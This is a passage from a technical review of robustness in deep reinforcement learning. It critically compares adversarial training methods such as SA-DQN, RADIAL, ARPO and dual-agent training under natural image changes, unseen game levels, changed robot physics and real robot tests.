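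- Perspective: the frame stretches as if seen from a slight angle, with its corners moving by at most one pixel in BankHeist and three in Pong.
- Blur: each pixel takes the median value of the 5 × 5 pixels around it in BankHeist, or 3 × 3 in Pong.
- Rotation: the frame turns by 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 3 degrees in Pong.
- Shift: the frame moves by one pixel in each direction in BankHeist, and by two pixels across and one down in Pong.

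Korkmaz again measures the damage by impact, the share of the score lost:

$$I=\frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Score}_{\text{min}}}$$

Pong's minimum score is −21, so an agent that drops from 21 to 0 has an impact of 21/42 = 0.5. This division makes games with different scoring systems comparable, but it measures each agent against its own clean score. Suppose the minimum is 0, one agent falls from 1,000 to 500, and another falls from 600 to 480. Their impacts are 0.5 and 0.2, yet the first agent still scores higher.

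The table gives the average impact over ten runs.

| Change | BankHeist, standard | BankHeist, SA-DQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.962 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.0 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
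| Rotation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These figures don't support the claim that standard agents are more robust. In nine of the twelve comparisons, every agent lost at least 96% of its score, so those comparisons provide no basis for ranking them. In the other three, SA-DQN lost the least.

The largest difference is for blur in BankHeist, where SA-DQN lost 0.3% of its score and the standard agent lost 98.3%. SA-DQN's advantage in Pong is much less certain. Its impact there is 0.805, which corresponds to a score of about −13 if the agent scores 21 on the ordinary screen. The standard error is 0.123, so the gap to the standard agent is only about 1.6 standard errors. RADIAL's advantage in Pong is smaller but more reliable, with a standard error of 0.021.

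Blur in Pong may also be an unfair test. A median filter deletes any object that fills less than half of its window, so a 3 × 3 filter would erase a ball of four pixels or fewer. No agent can play well if it can't see the ball, so a high impact would then be weak evidence of how the network was trained.

### Milder changes

Korkmaz's claim rests on a different experiment, which varied the strength of brightness changes, contrast changes, rotation and compression artefacts. Over a wide range of strengths, the standard agents lost less performance than the adversarially trained ones. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel, roughly 3 to 20 times the maximum pixel change allowed in adversarial training, produced an impact close to 1 in an adversarially trained agent but hardly affected a standard one.

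The two experiments are compatible. Suppose one agent fails when the screen becomes 3 levels brighter, and another fails only at 30. In a test at 40 levels, both have an impact of 1, but at 10 levels only the first fails. The table's brightness setting adds 40 levels and also raises the contrast, which is evidently enough to make even the standard agents fail. Korkmaz took all the table's settings from an earlier experiment on standard agents, where each setting had eliminated nearly the whole score in these two games.

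Milder changes matter more in most practical settings, because a camera or screen is more likely to become slightly brighter than to change so much that every agent fails. An agent that collapses at 3 levels would be a poor choice there. But the experiment with varying strengths did not include blur, which SA-DQN resisted far better than the standard agent in BankHeist. The evidence therefore supports the claim that standard agents cope better with mild changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression, which is narrower than Korkmaz's claim about robustness in general.

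*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, a 2024 workshop paper, repeats the broader claim. It also states that adversarially trained policies generalise less well than standard ones, and that an attacker without access to their weights can still defeat them.

### Whether spatial frequency explains both results

Korkmaz explains the losses by spatial frequency: training against high-frequency changes leaves agents more vulnerable to others. A small example shows how this could produce both the weakness to brightness and the resistance to blur. Take four neighbouring pixels and two filters, each of which multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds the results:

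- The averaging filter has weights ¼, ¼, ¼ and ¼.
- The contrast filter has weights ¼, −¼, ¼ and −¼.

An adversary who can change each pixel by up to ε can change either filter's output by at most ε. But brightening all four pixels by 20 levels raises the averaging filter's output by 20 and doesn't change the contrast filter's. A blur that replaces all four pixels with their average reduces the contrast filter's output to zero and doesn't change the averaging filter's.

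Neighbouring pixels in a game frame are usually similar, so their averages tend to produce larger signals than fine contrasts do and are harder for a faint perturbation to overwrite. An agent trained against such perturbations would then rely more on averages, so it would lose little from blur and a lot from a brighter screen. This matches Korkmaz's results, in which SA-DQN lost little from blur in BankHeist and, in another experiment, an adversarially trained agent lost a lot from brightness shifts. Similarly, adversarial training made Yin and colleagues' image classifiers better at handling blur and worse at handling fog.

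Other results in Korkmaz's table fit the frequency account less well. RADIAL trains against the same pixel budget as SA-DQN, but its BankHeist agent lost 98.5% of its score under blur. Under compression, which also removes high-frequency detail, SA-DQN lost 96% of its score in BankHeist and all of it in Pong. When brightness and contrast were changed in BankHeist, SA-DQN did slightly better than the standard agent, although the frequency account predicts that it should do worse.

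Shifting an image sideways changes the positions of its waves but hardly affects their strengths, except at the edges. Korkmaz's spectra record those strengths, so they barely change, yet a shift of one or two pixels ruined the performance of every agent in the table. A likelier explanation is that the agents have learned where on the screen each object should be. They would then misjudge distances in the shifted frame regardless of which frequencies they rely on.

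Frequency may thus partly explain the results for brightness and blur, but it does not predict which adversarially trained agent will perform well under which change. A more direct remedy would be to let the adversary change brightness during training. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest extending RADIAL's bounds to contrast and brightness, and cite methods for calculating such bounds. If the adversary could choose only one brightness shift for the whole frame, training could cover a shift of 20 levels without also covering every other pattern of pixel changes of that size.

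### RADIAL on unseen levels

Procgen is a collection of games with randomly generated levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Oikarinen and colleagues used three games: CoinRun, FruitBot (in which a robot collects fruit and avoids other objects) and Jumper (in which a rabbit looks for a carrot). They trained agents on 200 levels with either standard PPO or RADIAL-PPO, then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes on its training levels and 1,000 on levels from the game's full range.

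RADIAL needs a different loss for PPO than for a DQN. RADIAL-PPO calculates the range of probabilities that a perturbation within the budget could give the action, and uses the less favourable end. That is the lower end if the action turned out better than expected (a positive advantage A) and the upper end otherwise:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\underline\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if }A\ge0\\[2pt] \overline\pi(a\mid s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

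If the agent chooses a good action with probability 0.7, and perturbations could lower this to 0.5 or raise it to 0.85, the loss uses 0.5. For a bad action with probability 0.2 and a possible range of 0.1 to 0.35, it uses 0.35. The agent therefore has to make good actions likely, and bad ones unlikely, for every perturbed frame within the budget. This loss and the ordinary PPO loss had equal weight in training. The first 2.5 million of 25 million steps used no adversary, after which the budget rose gradually to 1/255.

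| Game | Agent | Levels | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | Standard PPO | Training | 30.20 | 25.72 | 8.79 |
| | | Unseen | 26.09 | 22.53 | 8.51 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | Training | 28.03 | 27.93 | 27.50 |
| | | Unseen | 26.08 | 26.06 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun | Standard PPO | Training | 8.31 | 6.36 | 3.32 |
| | | Unseen | 6.65 | 5.22 | 3.36 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | Training | 7.12 | 7.10 | 7.34 |
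| | | Unseen | 6.66 | 6.71 | 6.67 |
| Jumper | Standard PPO | Training | 8.69 | 6.61 | 3.42 |
| | | Unseen | 4.22 | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | Training | 6.59 | 6.70 | 6.83 |
| | | Unseen | 3.85 | 3.93 | 3.59 |

RADIAL-PPO's protection against pixel attacks clearly carries over to unseen levels in two of the games, FruitBot and CoinRun. Under attacks of size 5/255, it keeps nearly all its score on those levels, while standard PPO loses about two thirds of its score in FruitBot and half in CoinRun. In Jumper, neither agent does well on unseen levels even without an attack, and RADIAL-PPO's lead is 0.44 at 5/255 and almost nothing at 1/255.

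On new levels without an attack, RADIAL and standard PPO score practically the same in FruitBot and CoinRun, and RADIAL scores slightly lower in Jumper. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the gap between training and unseen levels is often smaller for RADIAL. In CoinRun, for example, it is 0.46, compared with 1.66 for standard PPO. But the smaller gap comes entirely from RADIAL's lower score on the training levels, so it does not show that RADIAL performs better on unseen levels.

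In the table, the agents always take the action with the highest probability. PPO agents normally draw their actions at random according to those probabilities, and Oikarinen and colleagues also tested them this way. Without an attack, standard PPO then did better on the unseen levels of all three games:

| Game, unseen levels | Standard PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 24.63 | 22.18 |
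| CoinRun | 7.99 | 7.14 |
| Jumper | 5.84 | 5.52 |

The differences in FruitBot and CoinRun are more than four standard errors, although these errors reflect only variation between episodes, not between separately trained agents. RADIAL's own results therefore give some support to the 2024 workshop paper's claim that adversarially trained agents generalise less well, at least on clean frames. They also show that "more robust on unseen levels" means more resistant to pixel attacks on those levels.

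In FruitBot, RADIAL was competitive with standard PPO on unseen levels when trained on 200 levels, but had difficulty when trained on only 10.

Unseen levels are also a fairly mild shift, because the same generator produces them by the same rules. The coin in CoinRun stays at the right-hand end, so these tests don't measure feature robustness. They also don't change the screen's brightness, so they neither confirm nor contradict what Korkmaz found with Atari agents.

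### An adversary that changes the style of the screen

RADIAL's adversary changes pixels slightly. If the aim is to play well on new levels, an adversary that changes backgrounds and textures may be more useful, because levels often differ in just these respects. Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such an adversary and called the method ARPO. It works as follows:

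1. A network trained on photographs summarises the frames the agent has seen, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into three groups by appearance.
2. A second network, the generator, redraws a frame from one group in the style of another, for example with a different background colour.
3. The generator learns to make the new frame look realistic and to keep enough information to recover the original. It also learns to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible.
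4. The agent learns to collect reward while keeping its action probabilities the same on both versions of the frame.

The agent's loss is

$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+\beta\,D\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x')\right)$$

where x is the original frame, x′ is the redrawn one and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent moves left with probability 0.8 on a blue background and 0.4 on a green one, the second term is positive, and training pushes the two probabilities together.

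Rahman and Xue trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 Procgen games, with three training runs per method. On unseen levels, ARPO's average score was higher than standard PPO's in seven games and lower in nine. Some gains were negligible, such as ARPO's 24.51 against PPO's 24.40 in FruitBot, and some losses were large, such as 2.88 against 6.40 in BossFight.

ARPO also did worse than PPO on BossFight's training levels, scoring 4.11 against 6.87, so part of the gap comes from learning the game less well. One possible reason is that the generator changes the textures of important objects as well as the background. If it makes a projectile hard to see, the training loss still pushes the agent to act as it did on the original frame, even though the information it needs may be missing. Rahman and Xue show examples of altered textures on essential objects but don't test whether this explains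 the low scores.

ARPO did better than PPO on a simulated walker, both with videos playing in the background and with changing body colours. This included distractions it had not seen in training, though the results varied considerably between runs.

### Two agents that perturb each other's representations

A style generator needs someone to decide how many groups of frames to use, and the clusters may not match the distinctions that matter in the game. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the generator by training two agents side by side. Each agent has an encoder ψ, which turns a frame into a list of numbers (a representation), and a policy π, which chooses an action from that list. For a frame s, agent 1 adds this term to its loss:

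$$D\left(\pi_1(\psi_1(s))\,\|\,\pi_1(\psi_2(s))\right)-D\left(\pi_2(\psi_2(s))\,\|\,\pi_2(\psi_1(s))\right)$$

Agent 1 is trained to make its own policy behave the same with either encoder, which reduces the first part. It is also trained to make the other agent's policy react strongly to the swap, which increases the second part. Agent 2 is trained the same way with the roles reversed.

Suppose encoder 1 records the background colour and encoder 2 does not. If agent 1's policy uses the colour, its actions will change when it receives encoder 2's representation, so the loss trains it to stop using the colour. The loss would also train agent 1 to ignore enemies if encoder 2 failed to record them, so the ordinary reward has to prevent this.

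Xie and Zhang also prove a lower bound on the return over all levels. If M is the probability that a random level belongs to the training set, the return over all levels is at least the training return minus

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}(1-M)$$

where r_max is the largest possible reward in one step. This is not much of a guarantee. Returns can't lie further apart than 2r_max/(1 − γ) in any case, and if 500 training levels are drawn from 100,000 equally likely ones, M is only 0.005. The bound then permits almost any drop in performance on new levels, so the case for the method depends on its experiments.

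In those experiments, agents trained on 500 levels of each of eight Procgen games at the hard setting. On the full range of levels, the two adversarial agents averaged 5.45 and 5.51, while standard PPO averaged 2.87. About 70% of the improvement came from two games, BigFish and FruitBot. Standard PPO did better in CaveFlyer, and the scores hardly differed in Dodgeball. The scores are averages over all of training, so an agent could score higher by learning faster as well as by ending with a better policy.

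Xie and Zhang report improvements on the training levels too, so their method seems to help agents learn these games. It is less clear how much of the gain on new levels comes from ignoring irrelevant features. Like Rahman and Xue, they judged their agents by scores on new levels, which don't show whether these forms of adversarial training also protect against pixel attacks.

### Changing what the picture shows

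Restyling a frame is meant to leave the correct action unchanged, but an adversary can also produce a convincing frame for which a different action would be correct. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SHIFT, which uses a diffusion model (a network that generates images by gradually removing noise). SHIFT's frames look realistic and fit with earlier frames, but differ from the true situation in ways that lead the agent to make a serious mistake.

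In a driving simulator, for example, the altered picture shows an empty crossing when a pedestrian is actually on it. In another version of the attack, the agent sees a false sequence of events in which the car has already passed the crossing. Brightening or rotating the real picture would leave the pedestrian in view.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack in Pong, Freeway, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator. The attack greatly reduced the scores of standard agents and of agents with various defences, including SA-DQN. SA-DQN kept more of its score than the standard agent in Freeway, but both lost almost every point in Pong. SA-DQN had no consistent advantage in Doom and scored lower than the standard agent in the driving simulator.

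Other defences use diffusion models to reconstruct the true frame before the agent acts. In Freeway, one handled ordinary pixel attacks well and lost only slightly more performance under a one-degree rotation or a one-pixel shift. The content-changing attack did considerably more damage. A denoiser can remove a faint pattern, but it has much less information to work with when the false frame looks like ordinary play. Sun and colleagues also report that Korkmaz's natural changes can defeat the kind of training SA-DQN uses, though this doesn't establish that standard agents would do better.

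These losses are not all evidence that the agents use poor features. A driver who relies on the right feature will also keep going if the picture contains no pedestrian. Defending against this requires other information, such as the memory of a pedestrian in an earlier frame or input from a second sensor, which a method that only stabilises the response to each frame can't supply. The attacker also uses knowledge of the agent's policy to choose the attack, so the results measure worst-case performance, not how often such errors would occur in normal use.

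### Where adversarial training helped and where it hurt

The results depend on what the adversary changed in training and what the experimenters changed in the test. Each row compares adversarial training with standard training.

| Change at test time | Adversary in training | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack on unseen Procgen levels | Pixels (RADIAL) | Large gain in FruitBot and CoinRun, little in Jumper |
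| Blur in Atari | Pixels (SA-DQN) | Large gain in BankHeist, uncertain gain in Pong |
| Blur in Atari | Pixels (RADIAL) | None in BankHeist, small gain in Pong |
| Mild changes in brightness, contrast, rotation or compression | Pixels | Harm |
| Stronger rotation, shift or perspective change | Pixels (SA-DQN, RADIAL) | Unclear, because all agents fail |
| Unseen Procgen levels, no attack | Pixels (RADIAL) | No gain, and some harm when actions are drawn at random |
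| Unseen Procgen levels, no attack | Style (ARPO) | Gain in 7 of 16 games, harm in 9 |
| Unseen Procgen levels, no attack | The other agent's representation | Gain in most of 8 games |

Korkmaz changed the picture but kept the game's layout, and Oikarinen and colleagues changed the layout but kept the brightness, so these experiments didn't test both changes together. Nobody in these studies moved CoinRun's coin away from the wall to see whether RADIAL-PPO would follow it. Testing RADIAL-PPO and standard PPO on the same levels, while brightening the screen in small steps and sometimes moving the coin, would measure all three kinds of robustness in the same agents.

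## Robots and simulated bodies under changed physics, sensors and scenes

A robot's motors wear out, its commands arrive late, and its load may get heavier, whereas an Atari agent's joystick always does the same thing. An adversary that alters only pixels or sensor readings during training doesn't directly produce these changes, but training against it might still help. Chen and colleagues tested many robust algorithms under the same shifts to find out where each one works.

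Their library, RobustRLlib, dates from October 2026 and contains 23 algorithms: 6 standard ones, 15 robust ones, and 2 that must also respect a safety limit. The tests cover 273 perturbation configurations, each specifying what changes, by how much and how often. Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, also changes observations, actions, dynamics, rewards and scenes, but Chen and colleagues count only four robust algorithms and no delays in its evaluation.

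### Twenty algorithms on one set of tests

Chen and colleagues' main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms across 220 configurations, with simulated walkers, robot arms and hands, mazes and vehicles. Half the configurations are for online algorithms, which learn by acting in the simulator, and half are for offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. The researchers trained each algorithm five times, froze the resulting policies and ran each policy for 20 episodes per condition.

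Most configurations change the physics, such as gravity, friction, the robot's build or the strength of its motors. A few disturb the actions, and none alter the observations. Each change has four levels. For the one-legged Hopper, gravity is 0.9 or 1.1 times normal at the mildest level and 0.6 or 1.4 times normal at the strongest.

To compare tasks, Chen and colleagues convert the average return R into a score:

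$$S=100\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

For Hopper, a random policy's return of −20 counts as 0 and an expert's 3,234 counts as 100, so a return of 1,607 scores 50.

Robust methods scored 10.3 points more than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the strongest, so their scores fell about 5 points further between the two levels. Robust training may have made the policies better in general without making them less sensitive to changed physics. The larger drop could also be a floor effect, since a policy that already scores badly has less room to fall.

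The gap also depends on which standard algorithm each robust method builds on. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the gain in two ways, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Type of method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the agent learns | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changes the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
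| Offline, changes how the agent learns | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The methods that generate possible futures look best on the second measure, but most of their lead comes from IQL, the strong offline algorithm they all build on.

The first row is evidence on whether one kind of robustness leads to another. It averages three methods, two of which, ATLA and ATLA-SA, train against false sensor readings. The tests change the physics and disturb the actions instead, yet the average gain is close to that of methods that vary the physics or apply forces during training. Some of the benefit of training against false readings may therefore carry over to these tests. But Chen and colleagues trained ATLA and ATLA-SA for about 5 million steps and their base algorithm, PPO, for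 only 2 million, so longer training could also explain part of the gain.

### Sensors, motors, physics and timing

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested one source of shift at a time on Hopper. The table lists the online method that did best on each. DR-SAC combines domain randomisation with the SAC algorithm, and ATLA-SA-PPO adds a memory and the penalty for changeable actions to ATLA.

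| What changes | Examples of tests | Best online method |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Weaker motors, pushes of 60 newtons | DR-SAC |
| Timing of commands | A delay of 8 milliseconds | DR-SAC |
| Observations | Random noise, attacks on the readings | ATLA-SA-PPO |
| Actions | Random noise, a constant offset, a force against the command | ATLA-SA-PPO |

DR-SAC and ATLA-SA each perform best on the kind of shift they were trained for and on one they weren't. DR-SAC's training varied gravity, the robot's build and motor strength, but not timing. ATLA-SA trained against an adversary that altered sensor readings but not the motors.

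ATLA-SA's training may help with motor errors because an agent that trains with false sensor readings also practices recovering from wrong movements. Suppose a reading is off by 0.05, and the network's command changes by twice as much as the reading. The command is then off by 0.1, and the body moves exactly as it would if the reading had been right and the motor had added the error. Training with motor errors doesn't give practice with false readings, because the agent still sees its true position.

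Another possible explanation for ATLA-SA's lead, unrelated to the adversary, is that it often uses extreme actions. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained a second agent to steer a navigating robot to the wrong goal by altering its actions. Policies that often used the most extreme actions available resisted this better, without any training for it. If a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and the network outputs 1.4, subtracting 0.2 still leaves full power. Only one of Chen and colleagues' five action tests alters the command before this limit applies, so the effect could explain at most part of ATLA-SA's lead. Chen and colleagues don't report how often ATLA-SA's commands reach the limit.

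The comparison has several other weaknesses:

- **Memory.** ATLA-SA's network can use the last 100 steps, so it may be able to work out from past movements that a motor has a constant offset. Most of the other policies see only the current state.
- **Training time.** As in the main comparison, ATLA-SA trained for much longer than PPO, and DR-SAC had only 1 million steps. Zhang and colleagues' original ATLA experiments gave ATLA the same advantage over PPO.
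- **Base algorithm.** SAC generally did better than PPO on the walking tasks, so DR-SAC's lead on dynamics may owe something to SAC. This can't explain why ATLA-SA, which builds on PPO, led on actions.
- **The attack on the sensors.** The gradient-based attack requires a network without memory, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they applied it to ATLA-SA. If the attack was weaker there, ATLA-SA's lead on observations is overstated.

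The experiment lacks a control agent trained using PPO with the same memory for 5 million steps, but without an adversary. If that agent did as well on the action tests, adversarial training would not explain the carry-over. The evidence also comes from only one simulated robot.

### Small changes to the next state

A change in physics can have a drastic effect over a whole episode but a tiny one at each step. Each control step in Hopper lasts 8 milliseconds. If gravity is 40% stronger, the robot falls only about 0.03 metres per second faster than normal after one step in the air. This difference grows with every step, reaching about 2 metres per second after half a second in the air.

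An adversary that may move the robot slightly at each step can therefore imitate stronger gravity. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, use this idea to train policies from recordings. They replace the search for the worst physics with a search for the worst nearby state:

$$\inf_{\hat P}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\left[V(s')\right]=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\left[\inf_{d(s',\bar s)\le\varepsilon}V(\bar s)\right]$$

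On the left, the adversary picks the most harmful transition model P̂ within distance ε of the recorded one, P. On the right, it replaces each next state s′ from the recorded model with the worst state s̄ within ε of s′. V is the value of a state. The right side is much easier to compute because it needs only the recorded states and small changes to them.

The equation is correct if the limit applies to every possible next state. Qiao and colleagues limit only the average distance, which allows a larger drop in value. Suppose a landing is worth 10 if the robot comes down within 0.15 of the expected spot and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, moving every landing by 0.1 leaves the expected value at 10. Moving half of them by 0.2 keeps the average distance at 0.1 but cuts the expected value to 5. Training on nearby states therefore covers a smaller range of changed physics than the equation suggests.

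As in Sinha and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, the small changes are to the true state rather than to the agent's observations.

Policies trained from recordings need some protection against changed physics. Qiao and colleagues used an earlier method to train a policy for the Hopper robot on recordings from two versions of the robot, then restricted how far its joints could turn. Performance fell by 40.9% under a medium restriction and 72.4% under a severe one. The losses were larger when the policy was trained with only a tenth of the recordings from the robot it was meant for. They report that their own method, DROCO, is more robust to changed dynamics at test time.

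### Combined shifts and hidden costs

A robot may face worn motors, noisy sensors and delays at once. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA-PPO, their strongest online method, and RORL, their strongest offline one, under such combinations. On Hopper, delaying commands by one or two control steps cut the score by about two thirds. On a task where an arm pushes an object, moving the goal by 25 centimetres lowered the score by about a quarter. With all the shifts combined, both methods fell below half their normal score.

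Changed dynamics hurt performance most in both tasks, but this depends on how large each change was. In the pushing task, the mass of the arm's parts could range from 0.03 to 32 times normal. Moving the goal by 25 centimetres is mild by comparison, so these results don't establish that dynamics matter more in general.

A policy can also score well while damaging the robot. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open a drawer, then changed friction, damping and delays beyond the ranges used in training. Domain randomisation with PPO opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, and so did SPiDR, a method that penalises actions whose safety is uncertain. Domain randomisation exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within it in 84%. The algorithms used the same base learner and the same amount of training, so this comparison is cleaner than the one on Hopper.

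### Blur and brightness in a robot's camera

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It builds on a network already trained on many images and texts. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, π0.5, on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse. They used no adversary. They then varied eight factors in a simulator and measured how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration.

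The policy kept 0.95 of its normal performance under the strongest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest blur. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the blur altered the image by only 13%, yet a brightness change that altered it seven times as much barely reduced performance.

Four pixels in a row show how this can happen. Suppose the edge of a battery slot gives the values 0, 0, 100 and 100:

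| Change | New values | ℓ2 size of the change | Largest step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 levels brighter | 50, 50, 150, 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Averaged with neighbours | 0, 33, 67, 100 | 47 | 33 |

Brightening changes the pixels about twice as much as blurring but leaves the edge intact. Blurring spreads the edge over several pixels, so a robot that needs to find the slot precisely may miss it.

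The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, because it doesn't show whether the information needed for the task is still there or whether the policy has learned to use what remains. Difficulty also differs between policies. The standard Atari agents in Korkmaz's tests lost nearly all their score under a strong change in brightness and contrast, while blur barely affected an SA-DQN agent in BankHeist.

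Chen and colleagues conclude that changes to the scene matter more for this policy than changes to the physics. That goes a little too far, because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of the strongest blur and the strongest gravity. The motor controllers, rather than the policy, may also be keeping the arms steady under changed gravity. The commands appear to be joint angles, and if an ordinary motor controller holds each joint at the requested angle, it will correct for much of the extra weight.

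A more useful scale would be based on the conditions the robot meets in practice. Chen and colleagues did this for two of the factors, using logs from the real robot. Its commands were about 83 milliseconds late and had errors of about 0.02 radians, which corresponds to the second of the four levels. The stronger levels are worse than anything recorded in those logs.

The scores measure how well the robot imitates a recording, so they don't show how often it would insert the battery. They also don't show how adversarial training would affect such a policy. The evidence on that comes from smaller networks trained on labelled examples.

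### Adversarial training on a physical robot

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network uses camera images to recognise gestures that switch the robot on or off. A second network uses distances measured by a laser scanner in 541 directions to select one of seven movements.

The gesture network was trained against FGSM attacks with budgets of 0, 1 and 2 brightness levels out of 255, then tested in seven scenarios, including one with a surgical mask and one in direct sunlight.

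| | No adversary | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images | 98.4% | 92.8% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy on training images (attacked if budget above 0) | 99.7% | 52.0% | 32.5% |
| Misread gestures in the seven scenarios | 2 | 2 | 18 |

With a budget of 2, the robot made 9 of its 18 mistakes in two simple scenarios, moving back and forth and standing idle, so the training had damaged its accuracy in general, not only under unusual conditions. The training also failed to make the network robust, since a network that always answered "idle" would get about 45% right. One likely reason is that Lechner and colleagues adjusted only the last few layers, leaving the earlier ones as vulnerable as before. Because the training failed, the experiment is limited evidence of how much accuracy is lost when a network does become robust.

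For the laser network, they replaced the small budget with a safety rule that the network must not output a forward movement when something is right in front of the robot. They used interval bound propagation to prove that the trained network satisfied this rule.

| Never drive forward if | Accuracy on new scans | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams measure under 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
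| One beam measures under 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One beam does, with other beams up to 4 m instead of 3 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a rule passed every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. An attacker could not do this to the networks with a rule, and under the first two rules they failed scenarios only while moving forward. In narrow spaces such as a hallway, the robot has to drive forward with objects close by, in situations that look much like the forbidden ones. Unlike a certificate for faint pixel changes, the rule gives a useful guarantee about a real danger, but it made the robot worse at its job.

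### Driving in autumn and at night

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models to test whether newer methods could reduce these drawbacks. They used larger networks, smoother activation functions and improved forms of adversarial training. One of their experiments comes close to directly testing whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to a change of scene.

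One study trained networks to steer a car from camera images recorded in summer and winter, with attack budgets from 0 to 8 levels out of 255. It then tested each network on 100 simulated drives in each of four conditions: summer, winter, and two that were absent from training, autumn and night.

Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter drives without leaving the road. After adversarial training with large budgets, no network could drive safely even in these familiar conditions. In the unfamiliar conditions, autumn and night, adversarial training made every type of network worse, especially in autumn. Standard training gave the best results over the four conditions together. Part of the loss in unfamiliar conditions must come from networks that had learned to drive less well in general, since large budgets also hurt driving in summer and winter.

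The results for gestures are less one-sided. Lechner and colleagues collected a new set of images to represent real use, and this time they adjusted all the layers. The table shows five of the combinations, with results averaged over five training runs for each. ResNets are convolutional networks, while vision transformers (ViTs) divide the image into patches and learn how these relate.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on fresh images | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
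|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Budget 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Large | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8, with disturbed weights | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The last row uses adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its input during training. This network scored 3 points higher on fresh images than the same network with standard training. The difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, but the result shows no sign of the usual drop in accuracy. Accuracy can be slightly higher in the last column because the attacks used a separate set of images.

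Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm from adversarial training still outweighs the gain by an order of magnitude, which is true of most of their models but not this one. On fresh images, it is about 5 points less accurate than ViT-Small, the best network with standard training, but ViT-Small gets less than 1% right under attack. They didn't include this combination in the driving test, so we don't know whether it would also keep a car on the road in autumn.

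## Opponents that produce adversarial observations by legal play

In a two-player game, a player can deliberately harm its opponent's policy without access to that policy's input, because the player's own body or pieces are part of what the opponent observes. The player can move them, within the rules, into positions that the opponent's policy handles badly. SA-DQN's adversary, by contrast, needs access to the policy's input, and autumn leaves and worn motors harm a policy by accident.

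None of the three definitions of robustness fits this case exactly. No perturbation budget applies, because one extra stone on a Go board can change an input entry by its full range, like the moving white bar in the Atari example. For the victim, the opponent is part of the environment, so a new opponent counts as a change in dynamics, even though the physics and the rules stay the same. Feature robustness is the closest fit, because the attack works only if the victim relies on something the opponent can manipulate.

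### Robots that win lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained a year earlier. The robots had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent competes against earlier versions of its opponent. Each robot senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

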